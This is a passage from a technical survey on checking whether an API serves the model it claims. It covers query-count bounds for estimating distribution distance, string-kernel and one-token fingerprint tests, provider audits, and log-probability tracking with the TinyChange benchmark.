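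Here $\sigma$ is the relative size of the noise, which is 0.019 in the example. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the examples show relative query counts rather than the actual number of queries needed.

### Estimating the distance from log-probabilities

For exact log-probabilities the method is short enough to derive in full. Call the two models' distributions over completions $\pi$ and $\mu$. Both add up to 1, so the total amount by which $\pi$ exceeds $\mu$ on some completions equals the total amount by which it falls short on others. The total variation distance is half the sum of the two, which is the same as either one alone:

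$$TV(\pi,\mu) = \sum_x \max\big(0,\ \pi(x)-\mu(x)\big)$$

Taking $\pi(x)$ out of the bracket turns the sum into an average over completions drawn from $\pi$:

$$TV(\pi,\mu) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\max\Big(0,\ 1-\mu(x)/\pi(x)\Big)$$

The tester has one model write a completion and computes its probability under both models. The completion scores 0 if the other model is at least as likely to write it. Otherwise, its score is the fraction by which the other model's probability is lower. For example, the earlier model answers "yes" 70% of the time, and its altered version does so 65% of the time. A "yes" from the original scores $1 - 0.65/0.70$, or about 0.071, and a "no" scores 0. The average score is $0.7 \times 0.071 = 0.05$, which is the distance between the two models.

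All the scores lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. It limits how far the average of $N$ independent scores is likely to stray from its expected value:

$$\Pr\big(|\text{average}-TV|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

For 90% confidence, the right side must be at most 0.1, which means $N \ge \ln(20)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this comes to 149.8, so 150 completions are enough.

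The length of the completions doesn't affect how many are needed, only how many queries each one takes. A completion of length $n$ takes $n$ queries to write, $n$ to compute its probability under $\pi$, and $n$ to compute its probability under $\mu$. For $n = 50$, 150 completions therefore take $3 \times 50 \times 150 = 22{,}500$ queries. A tester can save a third of these by writing each completion with log-probability queries, which also give its probability under $\pi$. The number of completions grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so without that saving, an estimate to within 0.01 takes 14,979 completions and about 2.2 million queries.

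Machine learning researchers more often measure such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which, unlike total variation, can be split into a sum of the average divergences at each token. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if one model can give a token that the other never gives, even if this happens only once in a million completions. In that case no sample gives a useful estimate of it, while the total variation distance hardly changes.

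### A coin at the end of a hidden path

Price and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order $n/\varepsilon^2$ with exact log-probabilities. Their proof uses a pair of models designed to be hard to compare. Each completion is a string of bits, and the first few bits select one of many equally likely blocks. Within a block, both models then follow the same secret path, a fixed sequence of bits that takes up most of the completion. The models can differ only at the last bit.

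Whether the two models differ within a block depends on a coin tossed in advance for that block. If it lands tails, both models write 0 or 1 with equal probability, and if it lands heads, one model always writes 0 and the other always writes 1. The distance between the models within a block is therefore 0 for tails and 1 for heads, and the overall distance is the share of blocks whose coin came up heads. Estimating this distance to within $\varepsilon$ means estimating the coin's bias to within $\varepsilon$, which takes order $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses.

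To see the result of one toss, the tester has to query the exact prefix that ends just before the last bit, because the two models make identical predictions everywhere else. Finding that prefix means finding the whole secret path, and each query reveals only about one bit of it. The answer gives the next bit if the tester has followed the path so far, and otherwise shows only that the guess was wrong. Counting the information gained shows that $B$ queries reveal on average at most order $B/n$ tosses, however the tester chooses them. With about $n$ queries per toss and $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses, the total is about $n/\varepsilon^2$. Noisy log-probabilities and sampled tokens contain no more information than exact log-probabilities, so the bound holds for them too.

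The factor of $n$ comes from counting one query per token. An ordinary API request that returns a whole completion, with the log-probability of each token, would follow the secret path to its end and reveal the coin at once. The lower bound therefore reflects the number of tokens better than the number of requests. Similarly, the 22,500 queries above require only 150 API requests if one model is behind an API that returns log-probabilities with its completions and the other is a reference copy on the tester's own machine.

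### When the API returns only tokens

Without log-probabilities, the tester has to estimate each token's probability by sending the same prefix many times and counting. Small errors at each token compound along the completion. With $r$ draws per prefix, the mean squared relative error in the probability of a whole completion is of order $nK/r$. To keep the resulting error in the distance below $\varepsilon$, $r$ has to be of order $nK/\varepsilon^2$. The distance is estimated by averaging over about $1/\varepsilon^2$ completions, each with $n$ prefixes, so this simple method takes on the order of $n^2K/\varepsilon^4$ queries.

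Price and colleagues remove a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ with a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo. They score many completions crudely, with few draws per prefix, then correct the average using more precise scores for fewer completions. To compute a correction, they score the same completion twice, once with $r$ draws and once with $2r$. The two scores are usually close, so estimating their average difference takes fewer completions. Each time they double the draws, they can halve the number of completions. Every level of precision therefore takes about the same number of queries, order $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$, and the number of levels grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

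This improves on several earlier results. *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) gave the first test in this setting that tolerates small differences. It takes $n^3m/\varepsilon^5$ queries, where $m$ is the vocabulary size. To estimate a token's probability, the test keeps drawing until that token has come up a set number of times, which takes very long if the token is rare. To limit the wait, it mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the model's predictions. This gives every token some probability, including those the model would never use, and as a result the number of queries grows with $m$. For Qwen's vocabulary, completions of 50 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{15}$ queries, compared with five million for the new method with $K = 20$.

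*Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) reduced the dependence on length to $n^2$ when one of the two distributions is known. Adar (2026), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, estimates the probability of a single binary string to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$ with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ prefix samples. Repeating this for $1/\varepsilon^2$ strings gives a distance estimate with $n^2/\varepsilon^4$ samples in total. Adar also proves that any method needs at least order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples to estimate the probability of a single string. The multilevel method needs fewer samples in total because only its average has to be accurate, so most of its estimates for individual completions can be poor.

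The lower bound for sampled tokens, about $nK/\varepsilon^2$, comes from a pair of models that output mostly filler. Until a label appears, each model outputs the same filler token with probability $1 - 1/n$ at each step, and one of $K - 1$ labels with probability $1/n$. The first model draws its label from a distribution $P$ and the second from a distribution $Q$. After a label, both output only filler. About 63% of completions contain a label, so the distance between the models is about 63% of the distance between $P$ and $Q$. Estimating the distance between $P$ and $Q$ from ordinary samples is known to take order $K/(\varepsilon^2\log K)$ samples. A prefix query has only a $1/n$ chance of returning a label, so the tester needs $n$ times as many queries.

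In practice, the disadvantage of sampled tokens is even larger than these formulas suggest. Price and colleagues ran the same estimator with both kinds of access on an artificial pair of models whose distance they knew. To reach a typical error of 0.05, it needed about 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with log-probabilities, and the gap widened at higher precision. Completions from real models also tend to contain at least one unlikely token. In 500-token stories from a small Qwen model, the rarest token in a typical completion had a probability of about 0.0008, so the tester would need more than a thousand draws at each position just to see every token appear again.

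### How much the log-probabilities vary

Real servers return slightly different log-probabilities for identical requests. The noisy case in the table assumes that the returned probabilities are right on average and vary from call to call with a relative standard deviation of $\sigma$. Exact log-probabilities are the case $\sigma = 0$. At the other extreme, a sampled token can be treated as a very noisy estimate that gives one token a probability of 1 and all others 0, with $\sigma^2$ just under $K$.

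In the upper bound, the noise term $n^2\sigma^2$ exceeds $n$ only for completions longer than $1/\sigma^2$ tokens. Price and colleagues measured a $\sigma$ of 0.019 for one serving program at a particular batch size, which makes that length about 2,800 tokens. At another batch size $\sigma$ was about 0.0003, which makes it about 11 million. Noisy log-probabilities are therefore almost as good as exact ones for completions of ordinary length.

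The team compared several software routines for attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones. One routine, from Nvidia's cuDNN library, gave varying results when a query ran alone in a fixed batch. Two others gave identical results for isolated queries and varied only when other requests shared the batch. Such noise makes a model appear to differ from itself. As the team averaged more repeated queries, the estimated distance between cuDNN and an "auto" setting that calls cuDNN kept shrinking, as expected. The distance between the two other routines levelled off above zero, so they produce different distributions from the same weights.

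Averaging works only if the repeats are close to independent, and on a real server each request can affect the server's state for the next one. The correlation between repeats was small in these experiments. On real serving programs, the multilevel method saved less computation than in theory. For 2,000-token completions, the best single number of repeats, chosen in hindsight, required up to 1.3 times as much computation as the multilevel method.

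### Detecting a difference without measuring it

A user who wants to know only whether the model has changed can use a test that distinguishes "identical" from "at least $\varepsilon$ apart", without estimating the distance. Adar and colleagues show that for binary tokens this takes about $n/\varepsilon^2$ prefix queries, up to logarithmic factors.

Their test has one model write a completion, picks a random position in it, and compares what the two models would write next. The difference between the models could be spread over all $n$ positions or concentrated in a few. If it is spread evenly, each position contributes a total variation distance of about $\varepsilon/n$, and by the square law the tester would need $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples to detect it at any one position. That was the previous best result. Adar's team instead measures the difference at each position by a chi-squared distance,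 and the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that distance. They prove that these distances add up to at least order $\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. An evenly spread difference then amounts to $\varepsilon^2/n$ per position, so $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples at a single position reveal it. If the entire difference is at one position, the tester has to try about $n$ positions but needs only $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples at each. Both cases therefore take about $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples in total, and testing for both, along with the cases in between, adds only a logarithmic factor.

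Part of the advantage over estimation comes from how queries are counted. Some of these queries return the whole rest of a completion, which Price and colleagues would count as up to $n$ queries. The test also extends to larger vocabularies, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but the tester must then be able to restrict the next token to a chosen set of candidates. With plain sampling, testing even a single token with $m$ equally likely values would take order $\sqrt{m}$ samples.

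Because of serving noise, a tester may prefer a tolerant test, which accepts any distance below $\varepsilon_1$ and reports any distance above $\varepsilon_2$. Kumar and colleagues note that tolerant testing and distance estimation take the same number of queries, up to logarithmic factors. An estimate accurate to within half the gap between the thresholds is enough to decide the tolerant test, and conversely a tester can find the distance by running tolerant tests with different thresholds.

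Tolerance is very expensive for a tester who has only whole completions. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, show that when the reference distribution is known and there are $k$ possible answers, the number of samples is, up to a logarithm, of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{k}{\log k}\,\max\left(\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2},\ \Big(\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2}\Big)^2\right)$$

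With $\varepsilon_1 = 0$ only the first part remains. The second part grows almost in proportion to $k$, and it is small enough to ignore only while $\varepsilon_1$ is below both $1/\sqrt{k}$ and $\varepsilon_2/k^{1/4}$. For 50 binary tokens, $1/\sqrt{k}$ is about 0.00000003, which is far too small to cover serving noise. Accepting distances below 0.05 and reporting those above 0.1 would raise the number of samples from billions to hundreds of trillions. With prefix queries, the estimators of Price and colleagues give tolerant tests directly, and the number of queries grows with $n$ or $n^2$ rather than exponentially.

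The best earlier lower bound for tolerant testing with prefix queries was $n/\log n$. Kumar and colleagues explain that it comes from distributions in which every token is independent of the ones before. Choosing the prefix doesn't help there, because the next token doesn't depend on it.

### Two programs serving the same weights

A test has to tolerate some difference between programs serving the same model. Price and colleagues estimated a total variation distance of 0.586 between vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, when both ran identical weights of Qwen3-0.6B. Each program generated 512 completions of 500 tokens from the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint", at temperature 1 with top-k sampling from 20 tokens. With access to both programs' probabilities, someone shown a single story could correctly guess which program generated it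 79% of the time.

The difference at each token is small. Where both programs kept the chosen token among their 20 candidates, its log-probabilities differed by about 0.05 (one standard deviation), which corresponds to a total variation distance of less than 0.03 per token. But if these differences are independent, they add up to about $0.05 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 1.1$ over a whole completion, so the probabilities the two programs give it typically differ by a factor of three. About half of the 0.586 comes instead from completions containing a token that one program ranks among its top 20 and the other ranks just outside, so the second program could never produce them.

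Such borderline cases become rarer as the candidate list gets longer. The distance was 0.86 with 5 candidates per token, 0.59 with 20, and 0.45 with 100. The distance also depended on the prompt. It was only 0.37 for a request for code, apparently because each token is more predictable in code, and the programs' results differ less for tokens that are nearly certain. In a separate run with longer completions, the distance rose from 0.54 at 500 tokens to 0.68 at 2,000, though SGLang ran short of memory and changed its batches, which accounts for some of the difference.

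The estimate depends heavily on batch size. To compute the probabilities, the team fed each completion back through the program one token at a time, as the program had generated it. The estimate was 0.586 with the original batches of 512, but 0.363 with batches of 256 and 0.423 with batches of 1,024. This shift is comparable in size to the effect of changing the prompt, although the two new figures aren't quite distances between the programs, because the completions still came from the original batches. Both programs also offer a faster function that scores a whole text in one call, but SGLang's version gave a probability of zero to 37% of the completions that SGLang had just written.

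A user who wants to accept every honest host of this model would have to set $\varepsilon_1$ above 0.586 for stories of this length. The distance can't exceed 1, so this leaves little room for detecting real changes. Shorter answers leave more room because the differences between honest hosts build up over fewer tokens. The result makes it less surprising that the live audit by Zhang and colleagues flagged nearly every pair of providers that offered the same model.

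### Why real tests need far fewer queries

For sampled tokens, the known upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of $n$, or 500 for a 500-token completion, and nobody knows where the true number of queries falls between them. Adar's result on single strings suggests that a better method would have to avoid estimating completions one by one, but it doesn't rule out such a method. Adar and colleagues leave open whether fewer than order $n$ queries could be enough just to detect a difference, even with binary tokens and a fixed $\varepsilon$.

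Either answer would have little effect on the tests people run. The test on 50-token completions described earlier sends 500 queries, while the worst-case bound for binary tokens of that length is in the tens of millions. The bounds have to cover pairs of models designed to be hard to tell apart, such as those that differ only in the last bit of a secret path. A change of weights or software usually shifts the probabilities at most tokens, and these shifts add up. For two distributions at a distance of 0.586, the error probabilities of the best likelihood-ratio test sum to at most $(1-0.586^2)^{N/2}$ after $N$ completions, which is below 10% at $N = 11$. A tester who could compute both programs' probabilities would therefore need at most 11 stories to tell vLLM from SGLang.

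In the worst case, the reference model also spreads its probability evenly over all possible completions. Canonne and colleagues extend Valiant and Valiant's instance-by-instance bound to tolerant tests, which also need fewer queries when a few completions have most of the probability.

Practical tests also aren't guaranteed to detect every possible change. String-kernel tests, for example, score two completions as similar if they share characters at the same positions. These tests are informative even when no completion repeats exactly, but they can miss a change that doesn't affect those similarities.

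## What do tests that read only text achieve with a few hundred queries?

Most later work on text-only testing refers to the string-kernel test of Gao and colleagues, which measures the similarity between completions of about 50 tokens.

### Comparing completions position by position

The tester sends each prompt several times to the reference and several times to the API. A kernel is a function $k$ that gives any two completions a similarity score. If both sides have the same distribution, two completions from one side are on average no more alike than two from opposite sides. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails to hold:

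$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent completions from the reference, $z$ and $z'$ are two from the API, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The tester estimates each average from all pairs of sampled completions that share a prompt.

Of the kernels that Gao's team tried, the Hamming kernel generally needed the fewest completions. It counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "a red car", "a red bus" and "a blue car", and the API answers with "the red van", "the old bus" and "the old car". The three pairs of reference answers have 2, 2 and 1 words in common at the same position, or 5/3 on average. For the API's answers the numbers are 1, 1 and 2, or 4/3 on average. Of the nine pairs with one answer from each side, five have one word in common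 and four have none, so the average is 5/9. The estimated MMD is

$$\frac{5}{3}+\frac{4}{3}-2\cdot\frac{5}{9}=\frac{17}{9}\approx 1.89$$

To find out whether 1.89 is more than chance would produce, the tester can use a permutation test. If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which answers came from which side. The tester therefore pools the six answers, divides them into two groups of three in each of the ten possible ways, and computes the score each time. The real division has the highest score, the next highest is 0.78, and the average of all ten is zero. The p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the real one if nothing has changed, is therefore 1/10.

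With three answers from each side, the p-value can't fall below 1/10, so the test can't reach significance at the 5% level. Four from each side is enough, because there are then 35 ways to divide the answers and the p-value can be as low as 1/35. With hundreds of answers, the tester shuffles them at random many times instead of listing every division.

Gao's team mostly used another method. They drew both samples from the reference 1,000 times to see how high the score went by chance. This requires many reference completions, and they had stored 15,000 per prompt. The permutation test gave similar power without the extra sampling.

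### Differences that the Hamming kernel ignores

Two completions from the reference have the same token at position $i$ with probability $\sum_v P_i(v)^2$, where $P_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at that position. Working out all three parts of the MMD in this way gives

$$\text{MMD} = \sum_i \sum_v \big(P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\big)^2$$

The MMD therefore depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model answers "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, and an altered version splits its answers evenly between "New Angeles" and "Los York". A person would notice the change after one answer, and the total variation distance is 1. But each word is as common at each position as before, so the MMD is zero and more queries don't help.

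In return, the tester has much less to estimate. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about $10^{255}$ completions of 50 tokens, but only 6.4 million combinations of a token and a position, most of which hardly ever occur. Ten completions from each side give 45 pairs within each side and 100 between the two sides. Few if any pairs will match exactly, but many will share some tokens.

With 250 completions a side from Llama-3 8B, the Hamming kernel detected 4-bit quantization 93% of the time, while a kernel that counts only exact matches detected it 5% of the time. On programming prompts, where answers probably repeat more often, the exact-match kernel reached 77%. Gao and colleagues also ran the collision score of Chan and colleagues. Classical tests of this kind gained a little power as completions grew from one token to five, then lost most of their power by 50 tokens.

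A kernel based on edit distance can align two texts that differ by an inserted word, which the Hamming kernel can't, but it still had only 15% power in the same 4-bit comparison. Its score shrinks exponentially with the number of edits, so it is also close to zero for most pairs of texts.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduced each text to a single number, such as its word count or how positive it sounds, and compared the two sets of numbers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They used samples of thousands of texts. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count alone was usually enough to detect a 3% shift in the mix of two OpenAI models.

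### What 250 completions can detect

The main experiment used 25 prompts, each a 100-character excerpt from Wikipedia in one of five languages, which the model had to continue. The team took an average of ten completions per prompt from each side, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 50 tokens, and allowed 5% false alarms. The altered models were either quantized or watermarked. A watermark is a slight bias in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognise its own text later. The median power was 77.4%, but the results varied widely between models:

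| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B caused alarms no more often than the original did.

The choice of prompts also greatly affects the power of the test. For Llama-3 8B, the power to detect 4-bit weights was 49% with 25 English excerpts and 100% with 25 French ones. For 8-bit weights, it was 11% with the English excerpts and 100% with the French. Using more prompts, with ten completions for each, also raised the power. Adding completions from only the reference model raised it slightly.

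The Hamming test was weakest at telling 16-bit weights from the full 32-bit ones. Its power rose slowly with more completions, while other tests in the comparison reached full power with enough of them. The difference may therefore lie in combinations of tokens that the Hamming kernel ignores. Few customers would mind missing this change, since 16-bit precision is commonly accepted.

Light fine-tuning was easier to detect. The test detected a change in Llama-3 8B more than half the time after one pass (42 steps) through 1,000 training examples at a low learning rate. This was true even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia excerpts.

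The team applied the kernel to characters to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. Ten completions per prompt were enough to detect every swap between model families with 100% power. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. When Llama-3.1 8B answered in place of Llama-3.1 70B, which would save a provider a lot of computation, the test's power was only 53%.

Subtle changes are harder to detect when a test compares characters instead of tokens. The power to detect 8-bit weights in Llama-3 8B fell from 79% to 30%. Using 50 completions per prompt, or 1,250 per side, raised it to 96%. Most APIs return text rather than tokens, so an outside tester using 250 queries can expect power closer to 30% than 79%.

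### The audit of summer 2024

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They set the false alarm rate at 1%. Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks.

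Each test cost less than a dollar in API charges, but the team repeated it ten times with different samples from a pool of up to 250 completions per prompt. An endpoint failed if at least half of the repetitions detected a difference.

Completions from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's completions also resembled each other more than the original's did, as they would at a lower temperature. The size of the difference therefore doesn't show that Perplexity was running another model.

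An endpoint could also pass while serving altered weights, because the strict threshold and the two accepted precisions both reduced the test's power. In simulations of the same procedure, 4-bit weights always failed, but an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B never did. Together AI disclosed at the time that it used quantization, and all its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

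Anyscale closed its endpoints while the team was still collecting answers, and the audit can't show what the other companies serve today.

### Asking for one word

Since classical counting tests work better on short answers, a tester can ask for short answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model gives the same few numbers most of the time, and these numbers differ between models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, on topics such as numbers, colours, animals and coin flips. For a typical question, the most common answer made up 71% of all answers.

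Bruckner measured the distance between two sets of answers and chose the threshold at which false alarms and misses were equally common. With about 120 one-word answers to eight of the 40 combinations of question and language, both error rates were 10.6%. Using all 40 combinations lowered both to 7.3%.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, from October 2026, turns the idea into a significance test called distributional fingerprint auditing. With each of five prompts, three in English and two in Chinese, the auditor asks the model to choose from a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. A program assigns each answer to one of these options, or to an extra category if it fits none. The reference fingerprint is 1,000 answers per prompt, usually from the developer's own API. Each audit takes 50 answers per prompt from the suspect endpoint.

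For each prompt, the auditor compares the two sets of counts with Pearson's chi-squared test:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Suppose a prompt offers two options, and the reference chose one of them 700 times out of 1,000 while the suspect endpoint chose it 25 times out of 50. The combined rate is 725 out of 1,050, or 69%. If the two endpoints are the same, the expected counts for this option are about 690.5 for the reference and 34.5 for the suspect. The chi-squared statistic, summed over both options and both endpoints, is 8.9, and chance alone would produce a value that high only 0.3% of the time.

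The auditor then has five p-values and needs one verdict. The Cauchy combination test transforms each p-value and takes the average:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\big(\pi(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j)\big), \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

The transformation turns small p-values into very large numbers. If the five p-values are 0.003, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the first becomes 106 and the other four become numbers between −1.4 and 1.4 that cancel out. $T$ is then 21.2 and the combined p-value is 0.015. One informative prompt can therefore be enough for an alarm, whereas averaging the p-values would give an unremarkable 0.4. The approximation also still works when the prompts are somewhat dependent, which is useful because requests to the same server can be affected by the same conditions.

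The same formula turns p-values close to 1 into large negative numbers, so a p-value of 0.997 on another prompt would cancel the 0.003. The published procedure assigns a p-value of 1 to any prompt on which both endpoints always give the same single answer. Taken literally, this would override all the evidence from the other prompts, so an implementation should cap such values or leave the prompt out.

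### How well the fingerprints separate models

The experiments covered 16 models from ten families and served each one under the name of every other, which made 240 pairs. With 250 requests per audit and 1,000 audits per pair, the average p-value was between 0.0001 and 0.001 for most pairs. The procedure raises any p-value below 0.0001 to that figure, so these averages are close to the lowest it can report. The hardest pair to detect was Tencent's Hy3 served as GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005. When the endpoint served the claimed model, the average was between 0.5 and 0.63.

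Fewer queries are often enough. The study measured the share of correct verdicts for four claimed models at different numbers of queries. With ten answers per prompt, or 50 requests, the share was close to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 97.8% for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. With 50 answers per prompt, it exceeded 99.5% for all four.

These percentages are averages over 15 substitutes and one honest endpoint, so false alarms have little effect on them. If the test detected every substitute but wrongly flagged the honest endpoint 8% of the time, the average would still be 99.5%.

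An audit of 250 queries cost between $0.003 and $0.048, depending on the model. The reference fingerprint takes another 5,000 queries, which cost between $0.06 and $0.96. The first audit therefore takes 5,250 queries in total, but the next audit of the same claimed model takes 250.

The stored fingerprints can also help identify the substitute model. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the candidate that best explained the answers was the actual substitute 99.9% of the time, though the substitute was always among the 15 candidates. A version of the same calculation estimates what share of requests went to the substitute.

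A relay can pass the audit by recognising the five prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. Bruckner suggests paraphrasing the questions for each audit, since a request for a random number is hard to tell from ordinary traffic.

### Alarms when the model is the same

The same study also tested 26 changes to the settings while keeping the model the same, with 100 audits for each combination of model and change. Only GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash went through all 26. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, caused alarms in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5, but some of them caused frequent alarms for the other three models. Instructions to answer directly, in lower case or in JSON, or to choose uniformly, caused alarms in 99% to 100% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. Larger changes, such as a persona or an instruction to prefer the last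 option, always caused alarms for GPT-6 Sol, but a few of them never did for Claude or DeepSeek.

Some of this sensitivity may come from the sampling settings. The audit requests top-p sampling at 0.8, so the server keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs for their probabilities to add up to at least 80%. Suppose a model gives its most likely token 79% probability and the next one 15%. The server keeps both and returns the first 84% of the time. If a small change raises the 79% to 81%, the server keeps only the first token and returns it every time.

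An alarm therefore shows that the endpoint behaves differently from the reference under the requested settings, but not why. That is still useful to a customer whose relay has added a hidden system prompt, but it isn't enough to show that a provider served the wrong model.

One remedy is to accept several configurations as honest, as Gao's team did with two precisions. With text fingerprints, each additional configuration requires another 5,000 reference queries. *API-TAIL* avoids most API charges for reference queries by using a local copy of the model. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints it checked.

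### Substitutes that closely resemble the original

All 240 pairs in the fingerprint study consist of two different released models, so the study doesn't cover a provider that saves money by quantizing the model it promised. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider that case in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and point out that substitutions are hard to detect when a user sees only inputs and outputs. According to Bruckner, they also show that simple comparisons of outputs fail because answers vary even when the provider is honest.

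The median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues report doesn't contradict this, because their test still flagged some quantized models, such as the 8-bit copies of Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B, hardly more often than the originals. How well the test works depends on how much quantization changes a particular model's text. An outsider can find out by quantizing a copy of the model and running the test on it, but only if the weights are public.

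A rough calculation shows how large such a change must be for the fingerprint test to detect it reliably. Suppose quantization affects only one of the five prompts, on which the original model chooses each of two options half the time. If the other four prompts' contributions cancel out, this prompt needs a p-value of about 0.01 for the combined p-value to reach 0.05. With 50 answers, the test reaches 95% power only if the share of one option rises from 50% to nearly 80%. Two unrelated models can easily differ that much, but such a shift would be very large for 8-bit weights.

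Sending more queries to the suspect endpoint has a limited benefit because the stored reference answers are also a sample. With 1,000 stored answers to the prompt, even an unlimited number of new answers wouldn't reliably reveal a shift of less than about seven percentage points. Detecting a shift of one percentage point would take at least 45,000 stored answers.

A test that sensitive would also react to small differences in how providers run the same weights. Even with Bruckner's much smaller samples, 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model differed at least as much as different models typically do.

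## How many queries do log-probabilities or a local copy of the model save?

A one-token answer gives the tester a single draw from the model's distribution. If the API also returns log-probabilities, the same query gives the probabilities of up to 20 tokens. When the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 51%, its log-probability rises by about 0.02. Price and colleagues measured 1.9% noise on a server in one case. At that noise level, a tester who knows the old average can detect the rise with about ten queries instead of 27,000. The estimate of ten queries assumes that noise is independent between queries.

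The saving is even larger for rare tokens. If a token's logit rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same, its log-probability rises by nearly 0.1 whether the token had a probability of 1% or 0.001%. A tester who sees only the output text would need about 100 million queries to detect the change in the 0.001% token, because it hardly ever appears.

### Why the tester can't simply check for equality

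Real servers return different log-probabilities for the same query even when the model hasn't changed. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, each token's log-probability kept fluctuating around its average. A check for exact equality would have raised constant false alarms. Without this serving noise, any difference between two lists of log-probabilities would prove a change, so a single query would often be enough.

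Some newer serving programs remove much of this noise. *CoRun* (2026) describes one that returned identical tokens and log-probabilities for 32 prompts whether they ran alone or in a batch, on each of three models. *Vosti* (2026) points out that logits can also depend on how the server divides a long prompt and whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request. An exact check would work only if the provider controlled all of these factors and kept the same hardware and settings.

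### Ten answers of one token

Log-probability tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, compares averages instead. The tester sends "x" ten times to each side and requests one token of output with its log-probabilities. The lists of likeliest tokens can vary between answers. If a token is missing from one list, the tester fills in the lowest log-probability on that list, since the true value can't be higher. The score is the average difference over all $m$ tokens that appear on either side:

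$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ on the two sides. If one token moves from −0.70 to −0.66 and another from −3.10 to −3.20, the score is 0.07. A permutation test then shows whether serving noise alone could have produced a score that high. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 answers into two groups of ten, so the p-value can be as low as about 0.00001.

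The choice of prompt hardly matters. The team tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest raised the ROC AUC by only about one percentage point over the prompt "x". Fine-tuning and quantization typically change weights throughout the model, so they tend to shift the probabilities slightly on any prompt.

### TinyChange

To find out how small a change each test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model:

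| Type of change | Smallest | Largest | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| Pruning (setting weights to zero), smallest weights first or at random | 0.1% of weights | All weights | 22 |
| Random noise added to every weight | Standard deviation 0.00003 | Standard deviation 1 | 16 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. Each training step uses one real conversation with GPT-4. These conversations resemble what the models already write, which makes the changes harder to detect.

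The team applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and ran 1,000 tests on each of the 290 altered versions. For log-probability tracking, they mixed the test prompts with random user requests to make the serving noise realistic.

Log-probability tracking had an average ROC AUC of 0.915 with 20 queries per test. A comparison of correct answers to algebra questions reached 0.878 with 2,000 queries, and the string-kernel test of Gao and colleagues reached 0.670 with 500. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap widely, so the clearest difference between them is price. Hourly tests cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $332 with the algebra questions.

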